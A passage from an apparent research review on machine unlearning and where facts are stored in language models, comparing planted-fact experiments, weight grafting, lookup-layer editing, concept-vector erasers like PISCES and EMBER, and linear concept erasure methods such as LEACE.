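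Boglioni and colleagues then asked which weights each unlearning method changed. Their localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of erasure than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each method, they tried several ways to measure this sign, such as the size of the change or whether it reversed the change made by planting, and kept the one that gave the highest score.

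In the smaller model, with email addresses as the target, the score was 0.515 for SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO and the strongest existing method they tested. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, one of the localizers in Lee and colleagues' comparison, both scored 0.500. An eraser called OracleGrad scored 0.915, but this was nearly guaranteed because it could change only weights in the forget groups. SimNPO's low score is not very surprising either, since it could change the whole model and many different changes can stop a model from giving an answer.

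Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned details could be recovered. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details leak at least once. Many people's email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

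The paper's own results include exceptions that narrow that conclusion. For the numerical details (phone numbers and driver's licences), SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, even though its localization score was at chance level. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some details are hard to erase wherever in the model the eraser acts. Even before the attack, OracleGrad sometimes erased less than SimNPO. In the larger model, 11.0% of the tokens in the phone-number answers were still correct after OracleGrad, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO.

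A bigger problem is that OracleGrad differed from SimNPO in more than location. It used another objective, Gradient Difference, which makes the forget-set answers less probable while continuing to train on the retain set. It also could change at most 15% of the weights, whereas SimNPO could change them all. LACUNA doesn't include the control that would separate these factors, which is to restrict Gradient Difference to an equally large random set of weights and then run the same attack. It does test the eraser on a model with nothing planted in the masked weights, but only to calculate the localization score.

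The missing control also makes the evidence on side effects harder to interpret. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. OracleGrad may have done less damage because it targeted the right weights or because it changed far fewer of them.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the location, and Boglioni and colleagues found a considerable one. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared what models lost and kept immediately after unlearning, while the main advantage that Boglioni and colleagues claim for precision appeared after further training. If erasing in the wrong place only counteracts the weights that learned the facts, further training could disturb the counteracting changes and bring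 back the old answers. Erasing in the right place at least alters those weights. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the Random models in the first experiment would leak more than the Oracle models under the same attack, which neither group tested.

The two experiments also arranged the facts differently. In LACUNA, the retain set was stored in weights that OracleGrad could not change. Lee and colleagues had trained their retain set into all the weights, including the 10% that later received the forget set. Their Oracle eraser therefore changed weights that also held the retain set, which might cancel much of the advantage of editing the right weights. Both experiments fixed where the target was stored, but only LACUNA also made it separable from the facts that should survive.

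A third planting experiment supports the view that where a fact is stored is a poor guide to where to edit it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters and built a score to recover where each had gone. The score identified the locations almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale as LACUNA's, but they were the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts. Unlearning through LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices in place of the full ones, gave the better result for 35 of the 36. Part of LoRA's advantage could be due to the technique rather than the place, since LoRA limits the form of a change as well as its location.

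Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the edit itself. Their score for a group of weights is

(predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (predicted nonspecific change),

with a small constant added to the denominator. The predictions come from the direction in which the unlearning method would first move the weights. When they used the score to choose equally large sets for NPO and for SimNPO, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. The target facts were the same in both cases, so if the score is even roughly right, the best weights to edit depend partly on the editing method. The weights that store a fact can't depend on a method that nobody has applied yet.

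They also compared different choices of weights on LACUNA under the same objective, a comparison Boglioni and colleagues had not made. Their own choice, which they could revise partway through, did better on average than the selected alternatives in all six comparisons with NPO and SimNPO. With Gradient Difference, the objective behind OracleGrad, the ranking changed substantially from one kind of personal detail to another, and several other ways of choosing weights still did better than theirs. So the choice of weights matters on LACUNA, but a choice that works well for one objective or type of fact may work poorly for another.

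### Moving weights between models

Planting shows what happens when researchers choose where a fact is stored. Weight transplantation can reveal something about where a fact is stored when researchers don't control the location. It requires two versions of a model, one from before it learned the fact and one from after. If copying some of the later model's weights into the earlier model transfers the fact, then the changes training made to those weights are sufficient to produce it.

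*Dynamic Weight Grafting* chooses between a model's fine-tuned and original weights at each token, so the model can use its fine-tuned weights while processing an actor's name and its original weights everywhere else. The fine-tuned models had learned 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two positions left performance at about its level before fine-tuning. In some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough by itself, so more than one place can be sufficient for recalling a fact, even when nobody has deliberately stored it in two places.

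Activation patching can't show where a fact is stored, because a copied activation includes everything that earlier layers have already computed. Transplanting weights doesn't change the information arriving from earlier layers, only what the model does with it.

A transplant may still carry more than the fact, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the form of the questions and answers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* controls for this by training a second model on text of the same form that lacks the facts. Moving weights from the fully trained model into this one tests for the facts alone. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and the attention output matrix, and using both only at the last token, recovered most of the performance.

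*Where Identity Lives* applies a simpler version to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, after fine-tuning it on invented people. Copying only the fine-tuned MLP weights into the original model restored about 80% of the effect of copying the MLP and attention weights together, measured by the probability of the right answers. Copying only the attention weights restored 58%. Since these add up to more than 100%, each set must be able to supply some of what the other does. The gain from adding one more layer of MLPs was largest at layers 8 to 15, which overlap the layers where causal tracing peaked (7 to 12). The weight transfer is better evidence of storage than the tracing, but it had no control for the form of the answers, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer.

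The same paper reports that the choice of layers has a large effect on unlearning. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NPO restricted to the seven MLP layers with the strongest traces lowered correct answers about the target people from 84% to 50%, and about other people from 83% to 77%. When restricted to seven randomly chosen layers, it lowered both to 0.7%. This comparison, which appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, uses one training run and a single stopping point for each set of layers, so the random layers may simply have received too strong an edit. Lee and colleagues drew whole trade-off curves to avoid this problem.

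### What planting leaves open

Ordinary training does not force a model to learn a fact in 5% of its weights. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result applies to models trained in the usual way, although they chose 10% partly because it let the model learn the forget set about as well as training all the weights would. LACUNA's restriction reduced memorization. Models that could use all their weights memorized more of the personal details, and models with masks of 1% or 2% failed to memorize them to a usable degree. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memory in ordinary dense models, which use all their weights on every input, "may not always be very localized".

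Planting facts does show that they have no natural location in a model. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered single weights, and the models memorized about equally well. If a model can learn someone's email address in almost any sufficiently large set of weights, then where ordinary training stores it probably depends on the details of that training and little on the address itself. The address could be concentrated in a few weights in one model and spread across many in another.

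A stored fact might also move during fine-tuning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on various tasks without restricting which weights could change, and tracked which components mattered most for each task. The important components shifted substantially, even for a task on which the model was more than 85% accurate before fine-tuning. Attention shifted much more than the MLPs, so factual knowledge may move less than other skills. However, the researchers measured these shifts by intervening on activations, and a change in which components a model uses doesn't prove that the stored information has moved.

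Even a planted fact depends on weights outside its mask. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues planted no details in the last two layers, but later trained those layers to answer questions about people. Editing only those layers could stop the model from giving out an email address without changing any of the weights that learned it.

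## The source of a fact and the machinery that reads it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that many localized edits change only the read-out and leave the stored fact alone. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing was little help in choosing where to edit. Guo and colleagues reply that tracing tends to find the components that produce the answer, and that edits work much better in the layers that supply the fact. Their paper makes the strongest case that localization helps, provided that researchers locate the right stage.

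### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

Suppose a model has to complete "Joe Montana plays the sport of". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J handle prompts of this kind, using about 1,200 facts for each model. They describe three steps:

1. At the last token of the name, early MLP layers add information about the subject.
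2. Information about the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at that last token extract the requested attribute from the enriched name.

These models process text from left to right, so what they compute at the name can't depend on a question that comes after it. The early layers therefore have to supply many facts about Joe Montana at once. To see which facts, Geva, Bastings and colleagues converted the activations at the end of each name into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For Montana, the top-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, not counting common words, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject.

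They tested the extraction step by preventing the last token from attending to the name. Blocking this attention in a run of middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%.

If this account is right, an edit to the extraction heads can stop the model from completing the sentence with "football" even though the name's representation still encodes football. The model might then retrieve that information through other heads when given a multiple-choice question. An edit to the early layers changes the information available to the model in every question format.

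The two stages partly overlap, though. Extraction heads often contain mappings from subjects to attributes in their weights, so the heads that read out a fact may also store part of it. The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-style models but reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

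### Editing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to predict whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so Guo and colleagues treated the MLPs in those layers as the place where the model looks up the sport. They made this choice by hand. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the information about the sport, but they left these heads out because earlier work had attributed the main role to the MLPs.

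They then fine-tuned only the lookup MLPs to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, while training the model to preserve the other athletes' sports and its ability to predict ordinary text. For comparison, they ran the same training on components chosen by causal tracing, attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing) or at random. They also ran it on all the MLPs and on the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights.

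With the prompt used in training, all the edits worked about equally well. With multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over usefully, and models with those edits chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing regained as much as 63% of the old answers, while models with lookup edits regained about 20%. After the output-based edits, probes could still recover the old sport from early layers almost perfectly.

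The multiple-choice result is the most convincing of these. The probe result is partly guaranteed, because any edit restricted to late layers leaves the activations before them unchanged. It does confirm that an output-based edit can suppress the old information while leaving it in the model.

The retraining result mainly shows that the components selected by causal tracing were a poor choice. Guo and colleagues describe several baselines as "competitive" with the lookup layers on this test, including randomly chosen MLPs and the whole model. The 20% appears to be an accuracy, and a model with no information about these athletes would guess the right one of three sports about a third of the time. A score below that suggests that the new answer was durable, but it doesn't show whether the old one was gone.

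It is also unclear whether causal tracing failed because it targeted the read-out. When Guo and colleagues edited 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected components that included 36% of the lookup weights and 30% of the extraction weights.

On CounterFact, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and changed fewer answers about similar subjects. Retraining the edited models there didn't show which method was better, because none regained more than 7%.

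The advantage nearly vanished when the task was to change a whole sport, for example by making every basketball player a golfer. Most selections then performed about equally well, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple choice. One possible reason is that the model can learn a single rule about basketball instead of a new fact about each player. A related experiment lowered the probability of "basketball" without supplying a replacement:

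| Weights trained | Basketball players still correct, original prompt | Still correct, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Here training the lookup layers clearly worked better than the two output-based methods, but training the whole model came fairly close to the lookup layers' result. Training random components is a poor baseline because it produced hardly any unlearning, perhaps since Guo and colleagues reused the training settings they had tuned for causal tracing.

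Each multiple-choice question had four options, so a model with no information about the players should score about 25%. Training all the MLPs came closest to that. A lower score isn't necessarily better, because a model that scores 11% is avoiding the right answer. It could do so by avoiding "basketball" for every athlete, which wouldn't lower its score on the retain set because none of those athletes play basketball.

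### Vectors that promote a concept

If unlearning removes a concept, weights that help produce it should change. Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for such changes in the value vectors of the MLPs in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025). Multiplying a value vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the vector promotes. One vector promotes "Harry", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry", which makes it a plausible place to look for knowledge about Harry Potter.

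LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 value vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector expressed a concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed a lot while answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 concept vectors, which make up the ConceptVectors benchmark.

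Unlearning methods such as Gradient Difference, DPO and NPO greatly changed the models' outputs about a concept but hardly changed its vector. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after unlearning was 0.999, where 1 means an identical direction. MEMIT and a strengthened version of RMU changed the vectors more, with similarities between 0.90 and 0.96.

Hong and colleagues also tested Needle, an eraser that damages only the known concept vector, which makes up less than 0.001% of the model's weights. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the original model's answer, with 1 for an exact match. After Needle, LLaMA scored 0.53 on questions about the target concept and 0.95 on unrelated questions. OLMo scored 0.33 and 0.79. Gradient Difference and the other fine-tuning methods lowered LLaMA's target score further, to between 0.12 and 0.25, but also reduced its score on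 unrelated questions to 0.30 or less.

Damaging one vector therefore disrupts much of a model's output about a concept but leaves a good deal intact. Hong and colleagues attribute what remains to other weights that encode the concept. Needle's success is also partly due to the benchmark's design, which includes only vectors whose damage changed the model's answers. Stronger evidence comes from the vectors that contributed to the model's answers before unlearning and were still there afterwards.

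The fine-tuned models seem to use these vectors less. On ordinary questions about ten of the concepts, the average activation of the concept vector in LLaMA was 2.50 before unlearning, 2.14 after Gradient Difference and 1.42 after DPO. An automated attack on the prompt raised the last two figures to 3.51 and 2.92, which shows that the unlearned models could still use the vectors. The attack doesn't specifically reverse unlearning, though, because it also raised the activation in the original model, to 4.02.

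### Editing part of a vector

A single value vector can promote several unrelated concepts, so damaging the whole vector may harm all of them. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, describe a method called PISCES that edits only the part related to the target. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set:

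value vector ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … ,

where each w is a feature and each m is the amount of it in the vector. PISCES has three steps:

1. It finds features that strongly promote or suppress words related to the concept. The researchers check these by hand and drop any whose removal lowers MMLU scores.
2. It selects the value vectors that contain large amounts of those features.
3. It changes the amounts, rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model.

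For a feature that normally promotes the concept, the edit sets its amount to −μ times the largest amount in any value vector of that layer. Suppose a vector contains 2 units of a Harry Potter feature and 5 of a boarding-school feature, and the largest amount of the Harry Potter feature in the layer is 3. With μ = 4, the edited vector contains −12 units of the Harry Potter feature and still 5 of the boarding-school feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of μ from 4 to 50.

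Researchers tested PISCES by erasing eleven concepts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and asking the models open-ended questions. After PISCES, Gemma kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the target concept and 84.1% on similar topics, compared with 21.8% and 77.2% after RMU. In Llama, the two methods were nearly tied on both measures. They differed more when the researchers trained the erased models on text about the concept that did not contain the test answers. Llama returned to 65.4% of its original accuracy after PISCES and 93.2% after RMU. Gemma returned to 51.5% after PISCES and 79.4% after RMU. It also returned to only 52.1% after MEMIT, but MEMIT had badly damaged its writing.

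PISCES worked better for concepts such as golf and baseball than for uranium, whose features matched it less closely. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, a closer match went with lower accuracy on the erased concept (a correlation of −0.72). This is some evidence that finding the right features matters, though eleven concepts is a small sample.

Barez and colleagues contrast PISCES with approaches that mainly suppress unwanted outputs, because PISCES changes the parameters associated with the concept. But changing parameters can also suppress outputs. In the example, the edited vector pushes against Harry Potter six times as hard as the original pushed towards it, so it could cancel contributions from weights that PISCES didn't change.

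A later experiment supports this concern. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested PISCES on eight concepts with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. (Suslik and Geva had also worked on PISCES.) Open-ended accuracy fell to 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama. Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 60.5% in Gemma and from 86.2% to 51.5% in Llama, even though the researchers had tuned PISCES for multiple choice.

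Suslik and colleagues describe PISCES as a method for suppressing what a model generates. It selects features by the words they promote, which may favour features close to the output. The gap between multiple-choice and generated answers doesn't prove that the source of the fact was untouched, since recognizing an answer among four options takes less knowledge than producing it. Llama lost more than half of its multiple-choice accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemma lost a little over a quarter.

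### The source or a better place to intervene

If an edit fails on a new question format, that is good evidence that the information is still in the model. Success is harder to interpret, because the lookup layers come before most of the machinery that uses an athlete's name. Changing the name's representation in those layers could affect every format even if the sport were stored somewhere else. Similarly, ROME can succeed in layers that did not store the fact.

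Guo and colleagues' random MLPs are a partial control for this. Training them gave worse results on multiple choice, so training an arbitrary set of MLPs isn't enough. But the random MLPs came from all depths, while the lookup MLPs were all early, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the lookup MLPs did better because they store the sport or because they act early.

Planted facts could help show whether an edit works because of its position in the network or because it changes the weights that store the fact. Researchers could teach a model which sports new athletes play by training only its late MLPs. They could then edit those MLPs in one copy of the model and the early MLPs in another, and test both copies with multiple-choice questions. If the early edits carried over to those questions just as well as the late ones, their success would come from their position. If only the edits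 to the planted weights carried over, the case for finding the source would be much stronger. Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted facts makes the first result plausible, but they did not compare early with late layers or test other question formats.

The successful edits were also at different depths. Guo and colleagues edited layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, while Hong and colleagues' concept vectors were in layers 12 to 27 of LLaMA 2 7B. Both models have 32 layers. Hong and colleagues had excluded early layers because the vectors there tended to express general or grammatical patterns. A model might store an athlete's sport and knowledge of Harry Potter differently, or store parts of the same knowledge at several depths. Neither study can rule out that its layers are simply effective places to intervene.

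Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, edits a concept before the first layer, in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model). It breaks the embeddings down into shared features and subtracts those related to the target concept, changing the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept. Across 18 concepts, EMBER alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 73.3% to 49.4% in Gemma and from 84.4% to 45.8% in Llama. Adding random noise to the same embeddings reduced accuracy only to 62.2% and 76.9%, so the direction of the edit mattered. After retraining on related text, Llama's accuracy was 47% with EMBER and RMU combined, compared with 70% with RMU alone.

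They conclude that embeddings hold knowledge that other erasers overlook. Geva, Bastings and colleagues had also found some attributes in the embeddings of a subject's name, though far fewer than later layers add. But editing an embedding could also stop later layers from recognizing the name and so retrieving knowledge they still hold. After EMBER and a matching edit to the MLPs, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in Harry Potter it requested more context, which fits either explanation.

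Questions in other languages could help decide between them. Suslik and colleagues expect that editing English tokens would not suppress a concept when the question uses tokens from another language. If a model answered such questions as well as it did before the edit, the knowledge behind those answers would have to be stored outside the embeddings that EMBER changed.

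## Concepts as directions: what a proof of erasure covers

Many researchers locate concepts along directions in the activations instead of in particular weights. On this view, moving an activation along a concept's direction makes it more "plural" or more "horse", and erasing the concept means removing the differences between activations along that direction. Researchers can support this kind of erasure with mathematical proofs as well as tests, but each proof covers only certain readers. A reader is anything that extracts a concept from activations, such as a probe or the model's own later layers.

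### From repeated projection to LEACE

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and removes the direction the classifier used. Other directions may still reveal the concept, so INLP trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats. Amnesic probing, from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, uses such an eraser to test whether a model depends on a concept, which an ordinary probe can't show. The researcher erases the concept at one layer, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse it does.

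An eraser that removes too much will make any concept look important. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) repeated an amnesic-probing experiment on BERT, with parts of speech as the concept. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removed 17 dimensions. Erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the concept's apparent location depended on the eraser.

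LEACE is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression, each further step away from the right answer adds at least as much loss as the step before. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the concept, or equivalently, when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Under a convex loss, replacing a linear predictor's outputs with their average for each concept value never increases the expected loss. If the average activations are equal, these average outputs are equal too, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

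Many transformations meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c is their covariance with the concept. The fraction has the same form as ROME's coefficient p, with c in place of the edited key. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a common way of deleting a concept, subtracting the part of an activation that lies along one direction, is a special case of LEACE. The two coincide when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

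The guarantee doesn't limit collateral damage. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older eraser called SAL, which can also guarantee linear guardedness, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69.

### Two attributes that usually agree

Suppose that Z records whether a caption mentions a horse and Y whether it mentions a rider. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, they agree 90% of the time, and the representation is simply (Z, Y). Both variances are 1, and the covariance between Z and Y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To erase Z, LEACE uses c = (1, 0.8). Here cᵀΣ⁻¹ is (1, 0), so the fraction in the formula equals Z and the result is

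(Z, Y) − Z · (1, 0.8) = (0, Y − 0.8Z).

Only one number is left, and it takes four values:

| Z | Y | Share of cases | Y − 0.8Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |

When Z is +1, the number averages 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and it also averages 0 when Z is −1. Its covariance with Z is therefore zero, so logistic regression can't do better than a constant prediction.

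Yet guessing that Z is +1 whenever the number is positive is right 90% of the time. This threshold is also a linear rule, but accuracy counts mistakes regardless of size, so it doesn't correspond to a convex loss. Using the number itself as the guess has an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 2.8² = 1.36, compared with 1 for always guessing zero, because the rare misses are so large. Belrose and colleagues' summary, that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", is too strong if detecting a concept means being right more often than chance.

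A nonlinear reader recovers Z exactly. The number's sign gives Y, and its size shows whether Z agrees with Y (0.2) or not (1.8).

The damage to Y also depends on the method used to predict it. Linear regression predicts Y perfectly before the erasure (R² = 1) but much less well afterwards (R² = 0.36), even though the sign still gives Y in every case. Linear regression can no longer predict Z at all, but a method that uses both sign and size can still recover both Y and Z.

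Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions became slightly less accurate (77.3%, down from 79.3%), and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the same erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

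### Gentler and stricter erasers

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to spare correlated information. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), removes all covariance with Z, as LEACE does, but leaves the covariance with Y unchanged. In the example, it produces

(0.8, 1) · (Y − 0.8Z) / 0.36,

which is the same single number at a different scale. Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two erasers remove the same directions, a linear reader retrained without a penalty on large weights will make the same predictions after either one. SPLINCE can still help when the reader is retrained with such a penalty or can't be retrained, as with the later layers of a finished language model.

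A stricter goal is to make the representation independent of Z, so that no reader of any kind can predict Z better than chance. In the example, this would destroy nearly all the information about Y. A guess based on the erased representation would match Z half the time. Y differs from Z in only 10% of cases, so the guess could match Y at most 60% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can survive in general and constructs an eraser that achieves independence. The construction assumes a finite set of representations with a known distribution, and that distribution may be hard to estimate from limited data.

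Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Several groups have tried to get closer to that goal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticises the limited guarantees of earlier nonlinear erasers and derives new guarantees for a method that combines independence with accurate reconstruction. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) track how much useful information is lost as their nonlinear eraser removes more of the concept. The loss was smaller in more capable models, whose representations were less entangled. This fits the idea that collateral damage depends on how much a concept shares with others, as well as on the quality of the eraser.

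Even complete independence doesn't protect Z from someone who already knows Y. After LEACE, such a person can subtract the remaining number from Y and divide by 0.8 to get Z. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. If Z and Y are associated, and a representation has no covariance with Z but keeps some linear information about Y, then it must still have covariance with Z among cases with the same Y. In the example, the total splits into two parts:

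covariance with Z = 0.288 (between the two values of Y) − 0.288 (within them) = 0.

Information about Y produces the first part, and the second part is needed to cancel it. SPLINCE keeps the information about Y by design, so it can't avoid the problem. A similar result holds for complete independence.

He and colleagues instead propose TC-LEACE, an eraser that removes only the covariance with Z among cases with the same Y. In the example, it leaves (0.8Y, Y). This preserves all of Y, and a reader can guess Z only from its association with Y, which still gives 90% accuracy. TC-LEACE is therefore useful only if it is acceptable to infer Z from Y.

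He and colleagues tested this on representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. Y was whether the image showed a collapsed lung, and Z was whether it showed a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. The scores below give the probability that a reader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

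| What the reader detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, so the erasure passed the usual check. But the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, and the linear reader became much worse at finding collapsed lungs. TC-LEACE undid most of that damage without making the tube easier to detect. Nonlinear readers could still detect the tube after either method. The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly associated, readers kept more than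 90% of their within-group advantage over chance after LEACE.

### Directions that change the answer without being used

Researchers also find directions by intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying an activation's position along it from one run into another changes the answer in the intended way. This can mislead because the trained direction may be a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found that such mixtures explained some of ROME's success.

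The simplest case in Makelov and colleagues' paper is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies the position along the diagonal (1, 1, 0) from a run where the input was 5. The first two units each rise by 2, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would give the same output, but here the first unit supplied the information about the other input, and the second passed it to the output along a route the network never normally uses. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes, any movement along a dormant direction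 produces activations that ordinary inputs do not.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that name two people and stop just before repeating the recipient's name, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave milk to". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. One direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Without its disconnected part, it reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads could not read. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers,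 so finding an effective direction in an MLP is poor evidence about what the MLP has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that good directions can fail the test for an illusion. In the small network, even the third unit's direction is partly disconnected, because raising that unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that removing the disconnected part leaves 20% of the third unit's effect and 40% of the supposedly illusory diagonal's. Rescaling the remaining parts to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, restores the full effect of both. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction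 artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, however, the test did separate the MLP direction from the residual-stream one.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues think a shift of nearly 50% from one component still matters, because several components contribute to the answer. Both groups agree that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this task. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. This objection weakens the case against DAS when it is used as its developers recommend, but applies less to inferences from editing, since a ROME edit is also fitted to one fact.

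*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem doesn't depend on dormant directions. The paper describes a hypothetical model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects correctly. One direction in its activations distinguishes "man" from "woman", and another controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". A learned direction can combine the two, so that changing the subject's gender seems to change the verb's number, even though the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such combinations in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

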